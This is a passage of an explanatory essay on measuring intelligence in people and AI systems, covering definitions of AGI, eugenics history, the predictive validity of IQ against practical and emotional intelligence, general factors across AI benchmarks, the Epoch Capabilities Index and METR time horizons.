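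Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with a fixed amount of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, has almost none for each. This would be decisive if every task had to be learned separately, but some skills carry over, as when a student who has learned to read uses that skill for law, cooking and train timetables. Skills can also interfere with each other during training, as they point out, so how much specialisation helps has to be worked out case by case.

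### Adaptability in place of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to replace AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have this intelligence if it could learn to outdo people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They expect such progress to come from many specialised systems, and think that different AIs should fold proteins and laundry.

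They think a definition of AI's goal should be achievable, consistent and testable, and that existing definitions don't meet these requirements. They consider Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent because it calls human ability general, and Legg and Hutter's unachievable because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. The second criticism is mistaken because Legg and Hutter were proposing a measure, which can be useful even if no system can reach the top of its scale.

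LeCun is not a pluralist in Oldenburg and colleagues' sense. Calling Carlsen bad at chess puts people and machines on one scale for chess, and the new proposal also uses a single measure, how fast a system learns new tasks. This measure has the same problem with weights. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in 1 day and welding in 30, while another needs 10 days for each. The second is faster on the ordinary average, at 10 days against 15.5, but the first is faster on the geometric mean, at about 5.5 days against 10. Goldfeder and colleagues also restrict the measure to tasks with "utility", which they leave for others to define.

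In May 2026 LeCun, by then at AMI Labs, still denied that language models were intelligent. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he argued that solving new problems without prior training shows intelligence, while having stored knowledge or skills does not. Four months later GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games, so his standard no longer clearly excludes language models.

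### Mitchell and Bender on machine progress

Microsoft researchers who studied GPT-4 in 2023 saw "sparks" of general intelligence and treated its poor planning as a missing component that engineers could add. Pluralists see such failures as signs that the model works in a fundamentally different way. They also suspect that rising scores mostly reflect developers getting better at their own benchmarks.

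Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warned in 2021 against treating each success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Oldenburg and colleagues recount that she borrowed a comparison from Stuart Dreyfus, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The comparison is a good warning against assuming that progress will continue, because an unexpected obstacle may lie ahead, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Pluralists have cited failures, mostly by models from 2023 and 2024, at everyday physical reasoning and at working out what others believe. Any of these failures that disappears in a later model was not a fundamental limit.

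Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, doubts that language models understand anything. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and starts impersonating one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never come across a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller concluded that nobody can learn what words mean from words alone.

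A present-day model would give passable advice about the bear, because so many people have written about bears. It is harder to explain from existing writing how a model learns a game without instructions. Bender could fairly answer that a model that sees images and learns from the results of its actions has more information than the octopus did. Her argument would then stand, but it would not apply to many current systems.

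### The case against AGI as a research goal

Someone could believe in a scale of intelligence and still think it is a bad goal for research. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term "AGI" makes people think they agree on a goal when they don't. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. According to press reports cited in the paper, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft instead required systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

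They also think vague goals lead to bad science. If nobody has said what a system is for, no experiment can show that it has failed. Calling a system general lets its developers put off deciding which tasks matter and who should choose them. Researchers may then follow fashion and money, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and give the people affected more say in choosing them, so they would presumably also object to making superhuman adaptable intelligence the field's one aim.

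They admit they can't rule out the objection that a better definition of AGI would solve these problems. But they reply that people want AGI as a goal mainly because they hope it will give the whole field a single vision, and that there is now too much hype around the word for a careful definition to help. If the field must have one goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, though it makes it obvious that somebody has to say which benefits and for whom.

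Their argument is about what researchers should do, so it doesn't show that intelligence can't be measured. They do say, correctly, that "intelligence", like "health", carries assumptions about which abilities are desirable. But doctors can measure blood pressure accurately while disagreeing about what a healthy life is.

### Eugenics and the ranking of people

Francis Galton, who first tried to measure intelligence, also coined the word "eugenics" for the project of improving the human population by controlling who has children. Binet had refused to say whether a child's low score was inherited or permanent. Henry Goddard, who brought Binet's scale to the United States, was sure it was usually both, and wanted to stop people with low scores from having children.

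In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman who had scored a mental age of nine on an intelligence test. Her mother had also scored low, and a social worker had thought Buck's baby daughter "not quite normal". But Buck's school record was satisfactory, and her daughter later made the honour roll. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws like Virginia's.

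The judgement of Buck and her daughter was inaccurate, and better evidence could have corrected it, but sterilising Buck would have been just as wrong if the score had been perfectly accurate. The eugenicists' use of tests also doesn't show that a modern test fails to predict school grades. But it is a reason to check a ranking carefully when it suits the people who make it. In 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham used US Army test results to rank European nationalities. Seven years later he withdrew the work as without foundation, partly because the tests had measured familiarity with English and American life.

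Stephen Cave's *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) places eugenics in a longer history in which men used claims of superior intelligence to justify ruling over women, slaves and colonised peoples. Cave suggests that this history also affects how people think about AI. People who believe that the more intelligent have a right to rule may readily imagine that a more intelligent machine would rule them.

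Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further in a 2024 paper, tracing the pursuit of AGI itself to movements with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. An idea's origins don't settle whether it is true, and many people who work on AGI have never held those views. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, Gebru and Torres also make an engineering objection that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a product under its normal operating conditions, they argue, and nobody can say what those conditions are for a system meant to do anything anywhere.

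## Do the wider competences predict anything in people that general ability does not?

People who disagree about whether intelligence has a single scale can still agree on how to check whether a test is useful. Suppose a bank considering a loan to the mathematician already knows her IQ, and a company offers to test her practical intelligence as well. The new score is worth paying for if it helps predict repayment among applicants with the same IQ. Psychologists call this incremental validity. A test without it might still measure something real, but it wouldn't help the bank.

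How much a second score adds depends on how well it predicts the outcome and on how closely it correlates with the first score:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the predictive validities of the two scores, r₁₂ is the correlation between them, and R is the validity of the best weighted combination. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) combined a test of general mental ability with each of 18 other hiring methods. They put the test's validity for job performance at 0.51.

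| Second measure | Its own validity | Correlation with *g* test | Validity of both together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Handwriting analysis | 0.02 | – | 0.51 | 0 |

Job knowledge tests predict job performance better than integrity tests do, but they add only half as much to a prediction based on general ability. People with high general ability tend to know more about their jobs, so their ability scores already partly predict their job knowledge scores. Integrity is unrelated to general ability, so an integrity test provides only information that the ability scores don't.

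If adding a test of a new competence to a short IQ test raises the correlation with success by only a few hundredths, the new test may just be measuring general ability (*g*) again. Suppose that *g* correlates at 0.5 with success in a job, and that two tests each have a loading of 0.8 on *g* but are otherwise unrelated to each other and to success. Each test will correlate at 0.40 with success, and the two together at 0.44. The second test adds 0.04 only because the first measures *g* imperfectly.

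### The record of general ability

Schmidt and Hunter's figure of 0.51 is for jobs of medium complexity and comes from a US government programme that covered more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. Validity was 0.58 for professional and managerial work and 0.23 for completely unskilled work. A later review, *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004), concluded that general ability predicts both the level of occupation people reach and how well they perform in it, and does so better than any other trait or than job experience.

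*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traced the 0.51 back to an average observed correlation of 0.28, which two corrections had raised. The first was Spearman's correction for unreliable measurement, applied to supervisors' ratings. The consistency of these ratings was estimated at 0.60, and dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 gives 0.36. The second correction raised 0.36 to 0.51 to adjust for restriction of range, the basketball effect, because employees usually differ less in ability than applicants do.

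Sackett and colleagues accept the first correction but reject the second, which assumed that applicants' test scores were about 50 percent more spread out than employees' scores. The employers in these studies had not used the test scores to hire anyone. Hiring by another method, such as interviews, narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that the method favours the same people as the tests. Such methods correlate with ability tests at 0.50 or less, which would usually narrow the spread by less than 10 percent. The assumed difference would require a correlation of at least 0.80. Without the second correction, and with data from several other reviews, their estimate is 0.31.

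Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that Sackett and colleagues relied on reasoning to judge how much range restriction there should be, when they could have checked the data. John Hunter, who made the original correction, had compared the spread of scores in each study with the spread in the workforce and found that scores varied less in the studies. Dismissals, promotions and people's choice of jobs can narrow the range of ability in a workplace even when no one was hired on a test.

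That objection is sound in principle, but the data only partly support it. In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett and colleagues report applying Hunter's method to newer studies from the same programme, with about 38,000 people, and estimating that the spread of scores was only 6 percent larger among applicants than among employees. They also cite a reanalysis of the older studies, Salgado and Moscoso's *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (2019), which found a smaller difference in spread than Hunter had. With a further adjustment that both sides consider reasonable, the reanalysis implies that employees' scores had 86 percent of the applicants' spread. Correcting 0.36 for that difference gives about 0.41, so the best figure for the original jobs probably lies between the two camps' estimates.

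The correlation between general ability and job performance is lower for present-day jobs. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), co-written by Sackett, combined 153 samples from this century, totalling 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after them. If the correlation is 0.51, about 79% of people who score in the top fifth will be above average at the job. That falls to 67% at 0.31 and 62% at 0.22.

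Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring*, find this decline paradoxical. Jobs have become more complex, and general ability matters more in complex jobs, so its validity should have risen. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability validity*, also found a steep fall over time, in 649 validity figures, and attribute it to the spread of higher education. When employers require a degree, the applicants for a given job have already been through years of selection on ability, so they differ less in ability. An ability test then predicts performance less well, even if the work demands as much ability as before.

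Cucina and Hayes have a stronger point about how job performance is measured. Nearly all of these figures predict supervisors' ratings, which also reflect how well the supervisor knows and likes the worker. In a set of studies where researchers watched people do tasks from their jobs, *g* correlated at 0.49 with performance on the tasks but at only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. Neither figure includes the disputed correction for range. Sackett and colleagues concede that their estimate covers only ratings, and that general ability probably matters more for training and technical work. The dispute continues, and *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping the tests in both hiring and admissions.

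A lower figure for *g* leaves more for other measures to explain, but Sackett and colleagues also lowered the estimates for most other hiring methods, by 0.10 to 0.20. Structured interviews had the highest validity. How much a second test adds can also depend on which test the employer already uses. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, estimate the validity of job knowledge tests at 0.40. If job knowledge still correlates at 0.48 with ability, the two tests together have a validity of 0.42. Adding a job knowledge test to an ability test therefore raises validity by 0.11, while adding an ability test to a job knowledge test raises it by only 0.02. Cucina and Hayes object that an employer who tests job knowledge is unwittingly testing *g*, since *g* helps people acquire the knowledge. That is true, and it explains why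 the employer might not need to test for *g* separately.

### Tacit knowledge

The most impressive result for practical intelligence comes from a 1990 study by Richard Wagner and Robert Sternberg. They gave 45 managers on a leadership course an IQ test and a test of tacit knowledge about management, and observers rated the managers' performance on two simulated business problems. IQ correlated with these ratings at 0.38 and tacit knowledge at 0.61. The two tests hardly correlated with each other. Tacit knowledge explained a further 32 percent of the variation in performance after IQ was taken into account, which is more than any hiring method in Schmidt and Hunter's review added to *g*.

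With only 45 people, however, a correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.8. The managers had also passed many rounds of selection before the course, which would weaken the correlation between IQ and everything else. The same problem affects Wagner and Sternberg's early finding that tacit knowledge is barely related to IQ. *Use of Situational Judgment Tests to Predict Job Performance* points out that their sample was Yale undergraduates, few of whom would have had low or even average scores.

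In the review *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003), Gottfredson argued that Sternberg's group had ignored much contrary evidence, and that its main claims rested on an "illusion of evidence enhanced by selective reporting of results". Sternberg replied in the same journal that his group had tested many kinds of people in several countries, and that *g* looks general only because psychologists usually give a narrow range of tests to people with similar schooling. He claimed that practical intelligence adds to general ability as a predictor, not that it should replace it.

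Since the two disagreed about which studies were representative, larger studies by other people are more helpful. Many employers now use situational judgement tests, which have the same format as Sternberg's. In 2007, Michael McDaniel and colleagues combined results for almost 25,000 people and found that these tests had a validity of 0.26. Adding a situational judgement test to a test of general ability raised validity by 0.03 to 0.05, and adding one to tests of ability and personality raised it by only 0.01 to 0.02.

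In the invented example, a second test based purely on *g* added 0.04, so a gain of that size is weak evidence for a separate intelligence. Situational tests do seem to measure more than *g*, because they also correlate with traits such as conscientiousness, but much of what they add may therefore be personality. Some of these tests also resemble ordinary ability tests, and the National Research Council's *Situations and Situational Judgment Tests* (2015) notes that measures of practical intelligence tend not to be useful when they do.

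Sternberg's best later evidence comes from his Rainbow Project, published in 2006, in which students at several American colleges took tests of creative and practical skill. Their high school grades and scores on the SAT, the main American admissions test, accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in their first-year college grades. Adding the new tests raised this to about 25 percent. The creative tests, which included telling a story aloud, contributed more than the practical ones, so the result supports Sternberg's wider theory better than it supports the idea of practical intelligence.

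Psychologists long thought that the narrower abilities already in the CHC model added almost nothing to *g* in predicting job performance. *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* suggests that earlier researchers mostly studied the narrow abilities closest to *g*, such as verbal and numerical ability, which had the least to add.

### Emotional intelligence

In 2014, Carolyn MacCann and colleagues found that emotional intelligence had a loading of 0.80 on *g*. That means *g* accounts for 64 percent of the differences between people in emotional intelligence, so anything emotional intelligence predicts beyond *g* has to come from the remaining 36 percent.

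How well emotional intelligence predicts job performance depends largely on how researchers measure it. In 2010, Dana Joseph and Daniel Newman combined the available studies. Tests with problems to solve, like Mayer and Salovey's, had a validity of 0.18 and added almost nothing to predictions based on general ability and personality. Questionnaires in which people describe their own emotional skills, often along with their optimism and persistence, had a validity of 0.47 and added a great deal. This is odd, because tests would be expected to work better than people's descriptions of their own abilities.

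Joseph, Newman and two colleagues explained most of it in 2015. When they included more studies, the figure for the questionnaires fell to 0.29. The questionnaires also turned out to combine things psychologists already measured, such as conscientiousness, emotional stability, confidence and people's opinion of their own work. When they held these constant, the questionnaires no longer predicted performance, so an employer could get the same information from an ordinary personality test.

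Emotional intelligence tests that set problems to solve do better in some settings. In the 2010 review, emotional intelligence helped in jobs that require people to manage their feelings in front of others, such as nursing and sales, and was a slight disadvantage in other jobs. In 2020 MacCann and colleagues reviewed 158 studies of school and university students. Tested emotional intelligence correlated with academic performance at 0.24. Beyond general ability and personality, skill in understanding emotions accounted for 3.9 percent of the variation in performance, and skill in managing them for 3.6 percent. Understanding emotions may help students interpret novels, and managing them may help students cope with exam nerves and get on with teachers. These effects are modest, but they come from large samples and remain after stricter controls than most studies of tacit knowledge used.

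### Wise reasoning and rational thinking

Wisdom is supposed to help people live well, so job performance is a narrow test of it. In 2013, Igor Grossmann and colleagues looked at well-being instead. They interviewed roughly 240 adults from the Ann Arbor area of Michigan about social conflicts, including disputes between ethnic groups and quarrels from a newspaper advice column. Raters judged how far each person recognised other points of view, admitted uncertainty and looked for compromise.

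People who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with life, had better relationships and brooded less. They were also more likely to be alive at a later follow-up. These associations remained when the researchers held income, education, verbal ability and several personality traits constant. Scores on the intelligence tests had no relation to well-being, so wise reasoning predicts an outcome that *g* does not.

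The study can't show that wise reasoning makes people happier. People who are calm and happily married may find it easier to see both sides of a quarrel. To find out which comes first, researchers would need to follow people for years or teach some of them to reason more wisely. One moderately sized sample from a university town is also weak evidence for a general conclusion. Still, the study illustrates that the answer depends on the outcome being predicted. *g* would have a less impressive record if psychologists had spent a century predicting contentment rather than grades and supervisors' ratings.

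Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested whether people with high test scores avoid well-known errors in thinking. In one of their problems, a disease threatens 600 people. One group of students chooses between a programme that will certainly save 200 and a gamble that might save everyone. Another group gets the same choice but is told that 400 will certainly die under the first programme. Most people prefer the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second. In studies published in 2008, students with high SAT scores changed their preference with the wording about as much as other students did.

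Stanovich and West found a similar lack of connection for several other biases, including judging evidence by whether it favours one's own side. High scorers did better on some problems, especially when they could see that an intuitive answer conflicted with logic. They also do better on the disease problem if they see both versions, which shows them that their answers should be consistent. Stanovich concludes that intelligence tests measure how well people can reason when they realise they need to, but not how readily they realise it. The mathematician with the furniture shop would have seen at once that the sales forecast was unreliable if someone had asked her to check it.

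Rationality as a whole is still closely related to intelligence. When Stanovich and his colleagues later built a comprehensive test of rational thinking, total scores correlated with general ability at about 0.70, roughly as high as the correlations between some intelligence tests.

In 2007, Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff examined whether rational thinking predicts anything further. They gave 360 people from the Pittsburgh area tests of decision-making, such as whether changes in wording swayed their choices and whether they were as accurate as they thought. They also asked about bad outcomes that better decisions might have prevented, from throwing away spoiled groceries and missing flights to bankruptcy. People who did better on the tests reported fewer of these outcomes, with a correlation of 0.29, and a relationship remained after the researchers took general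 ability and social background into account. The outcomes were self-reported, and some people may have left out embarrassing ones. But they are close to what most people have in mind when they say that somebody clever has no sense.

### Racetracks and markets

Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker's 1986 study of gamblers is probably the most famous evidence that IQ can be irrelevant to complicated thinking. They studied thirty men who went to a harness-racing track in Delaware nearly every day. Ceci and Liker asked the men to predict which horses the betting public would favour, and classed the fourteen best as experts. The experts' average IQ was about 101 and the others' was about 99. When the men compared horses in fifty imaginary races, the experts combined more facts, and in more complicated ways. Experts with IQs in the low 80s reasoned about horses in a more complex way than non-experts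 with IQs in the 120s.

Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry objected in 1988 that the sample was too small, and the measures too unreliable, to establish that IQ made no difference. With thirty men, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.36, which is higher than Sackett and colleagues' estimate of how well *g* predicts performance in ordinary jobs. So IQ may have mattered as much for the handicappers as *g* does in ordinary jobs. Men who learned slowly may also have lost too much money to keep coming every day. The study does show that a person with a low IQ can, after years of practice, reason about a familiar subject in ways that their score would not lead anyone to expect.

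The Recife street sellers calculated far better at their stalls than on paper, but concrete problems closed much of that gap even without a real customer. When Terezinha Carraher and her colleagues gave the five children word problems about shopping and similar situations, the children got 74 percent right, twice their score on bare sums.

Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Nature* in 2025. They studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all of them could calculate the price of an awkward combination of goods and give the right change, and they could solve invented market problems about goods they didn't sell. But they did badly at school-style sums that were no harder. The researchers ruled out several simple explanations, including memorised prices, help from others and nervousness about unfamiliar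 questions.

The researchers then tested 471 children from nearby schools who had never sold anything. These children were better than the working children at simple abstract sums. But they relied on slow written methods and had trouble combining several operations, and only 1 percent of them could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right.

Neither study measured *g*, so they can't show that market arithmetic predicts anything beyond it. A difference between the two groups also doesn't rule out a correlation within them, since the market children who calculate best at work may also be the best of that group at school sums. But the results should make both sides cautious. School sums badly underestimated the working children's arithmetic, as in Recife, yet if those children had a general practical intelligence, it didn't help them with school sums. Each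 group's skill looks more like knowledge of one kind of problem than like a second general ability.

### What a small gain is worth

Testing people's judgement about situations at work as well as *g* raises the correlation with job performance by about 0.03 to 0.05, though part of this gain may come from personality. Skill in understanding and managing emotions slightly improves predictions of academic results, and perhaps of performance in jobs that involve a lot of contact with people. Wise reasoning and good decision-making help to predict well-being and the avoidance of mishaps, but only a few studies show this. Gardner's other intelligences have hardly been tested. None of these improves predictions of job performance as much as honesty does. Even on revised figures, where integrity tests and general ability each correlate 0.31 with job performance, the two together reach 0.44. So the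 critics of IQ tests are right that the tests leave out much of what makes people good at their jobs, but a large part of what is left out is character rather than another kind of intelligence.

Small gains can still be valuable. According to a formula that Schmidt and Hunter use, the yearly gain from better hiring, per person hired, is:

increase in validity × standard deviation of output in money × average test score of those hired, in standard deviations

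They estimate that the standard deviation of the value of employees' yearly output is at least 40 percent of salary, or $16,000 in a job that pays $40,000. If a company hires the better-scoring half of its applicants, their average score is about 0.8 standard deviations above that of all applicants. An ability test with a validity of 0.31 is worth about $4,000 a year for each person hired. A situational test that adds 0.04 to the validity is worth another $500 a year per person, or $250,000 for a hundred people who stay five years. The calculation assumes that applicants accept the offers they get and that ratings reflect real output, so the true gain is probably smaller, but it would still easily cover the cost of a short questionnaire.

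A competence can also have a tiny effect on any one occasion and a large one over a lifetime. In 1985 the psychologist Robert Abelson calculated that differences in batters' skill explain about a third of 1 percent of the variation in a single turn at bat in professional baseball, which corresponds to a correlation of less than 0.06. Skill still matters to a team because a player bats hundreds of times in a season and luck largely evens out. Likewise, a manager who is slightly better than average at noticing that an employee is unhappy may see little benefit on any given day, but over twenty years this skill might determine which employees stay.

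## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

People who score well on one cognitive test tend to score well on others. Researchers can check whether the same is true of AI models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. They correlate the scores and calculate how much of the variation among models one general factor explains. In people, such a factor usually explains between 40 and 50 percent of the variation.

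Ryan Burnell, Andrew Conway (who co-developed process overlap theory) and two colleagues published the first such study in 2023. They analysed the scores of 29 language models on 34 tasks and found three correlated factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. But their three-factor model fitted the scores poorly by the usual standards, as Kearns points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025).

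A year later David Ilić and Gilles Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They could not fit separate factors for fluid reasoning, knowledge and other broad abilities from the CHC model. Instead, one general factor with an average loading of 0.81 accounted for about 66 percent of the variation. They preferred to call this factor general achievement rather than intelligence. According to Krakauer, they thought it resembled crystallized ability and saw little evidence of fluid ability. A model trained on every textbook will do well in most subjects, whether or not it can solve unfamiliar problems. However, their data date from March 2024, long before any model could learn the ARC-AGI-3 games.

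In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks and again found one factor, this time explaining 75 percent of the variation. They suspected that the benchmarks were too alike to reveal weaknesses in basic abilities. So they gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people: Raven's matrices, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, and a search for tokens hidden in boxes, where reopening a box already found empty counts as an error.

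Combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09. Both figures are imprecise because they come from just ten models. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97 for the combined scores, and from about −0.6 to 0.7 for the picture matrices.

People got 81 percent of the picture puzzles right but only about 44 percent of similar puzzles made of letters and symbols, though just nine people tried the second kind. Models tended to do better with text. In the search for tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures alone and 0.99 when it also had a written description that added no new information. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember where they have looked, while models struggle to use information they have been given.

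### The rise and fall of a general factor

Suppose a psychologist tested people aged 4 to 18 on vocabulary, arithmetic and the high jump. Their scores would correlate strongly, because older children do better at all three. IQ testers avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age. Studies of AI often compare models released years apart, so a general factor might only reflect that newer models are better.

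Krakauer tried to remove this effect. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though more than half the scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among these models, one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation. For each benchmark, he then fitted a straight line to the rise in scores with release date, and kept only each model's distance above or below the line.

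After adjusting for release date, the general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, and all ten correlations stayed positive. So a model that is better at programming than expected for its release date is usually better at science too. This is the best evidence that the factor reflects more than the passage of time. Adjusting for date doesn't remove every difference of that kind, though, because progress does not follow a straight line and companies release large and small models in the same month.

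Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

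He thinks abilities rose together while every company was improving its models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more text. The general factor then weakened as companies began to specialise. The last period includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their advantage over other models seemed greater in hard reasoning than in general knowledge.

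The 64 percent figure is hardly evidence for or against a general factor, because with so few models one factor can look large by chance. As a check, Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which destroys any real connection between benchmarks, and recalculated the factors. With seven models, one shuffle in twenty produced a factor with a share of about 64 percent or more. Having only four models would make such a result more likely, and four are too few for the check to work. The last row of the table is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none. Krakauer treats the apparent second factor in that period as only suggestive.

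The earlier fall, from 92 to 80 percent, is based on one group of eight models and another of seven. Krakauer considers it real, because models released within a few months of one another have had little time to improve together. But in groups that small, the correlation between two benchmarks could easily drop from 0.90 to 0.73 by chance. Leading models were also nearing full marks on several of these tests, and correlations shrink when scores bunch together. When he pools all the models, the largest factor's share on the four benchmarks stays above 90 percent throughout. His data support a strong general factor on these benchmarks up to 2025, but don't establish that it has since weakened.

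Krakauer's claim that models trade one ability for another is weaker still. When he subtracted the general factor, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But a pupil who scores above their own average in some subjects must score below it in others. Similarly, when five benchmarks count about equally towards the general factor, subtracting it makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25 by arithmetic alone. Even after the subtraction, competition mathematics still correlated positively with science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests narrower abilities beneath the general one.

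### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Developers stop reporting old benchmarks once models master them, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common. The research organisation Epoch AI gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. It estimates all of these together, looking for the values that best reproduce the known scores with this formula:

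expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the difficulty is 150 and the slope is 0.1, a model with an ability of 160 should score 73 percent and one with an ability of 170 should score 88 percent. With a slope of 0.3, the model at 160 would already score 95 percent, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish it from better models. Because some models took both old and new tests, models that took only one or the other can be placed on the same scale, much as players who have never met can be compared by their chess ratings.

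Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score, and a highly specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its field.

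Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI ability has equal units. He is right about the ECI, because stretching the top of the scale and redrawing the curves to match would leave the predicted benchmark scores unchanged. The index supports ranking Fable 5.2 above GPT-5 and GPT-5 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it can't show which gap in ability is larger, even though one is 24 points and the other 20.

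A single ability reproduces the benchmark scores well, but not perfectly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the main dimension accounted for about half the variation in scores. A second dimension, drawn from what the first left unexplained, was just large enough that it was unlikely to be due to chance. Models high on this second dimension were good at operating computers and doing office tasks, but bad at interpreting video and at the hardest mathematics. The combination puzzled the analyst until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models highest on the dimension were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

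Two models with the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can differ in ways that matter to a buyer. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model with a general score of 155 might score 160 in mathematics.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. A model that completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and half of four-hour tasks has a horizon of four hours, even if it finishes the four-hour tasks in twenty minutes.

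The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. They used a new set of harder tasks because METR's older set had become unreliable above 16 hours. The older set contained few tasks that the best models couldn't do, which made estimates very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

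The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So tasks of similar length must differ in some other way that strongly affects whether the model succeeds.

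METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, METR found time horizons growing at similar exponential rates but from very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or more. So progress can be broad while ability stays very uneven. Models also lag on tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

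OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the same unevenness inside one company. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of its coding agents on research tasks that take people two to four hours doubled, from 23 to 46 percent. In a breakdown by type of task, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring a training run but only 35 percent of the time at launching one. Naam uses such company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart and the ECI greatly overestimate how long a task AI can complete in real research. He is objecting to extending the charts to messier work, and METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs.

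### Why scores on different benchmarks go together

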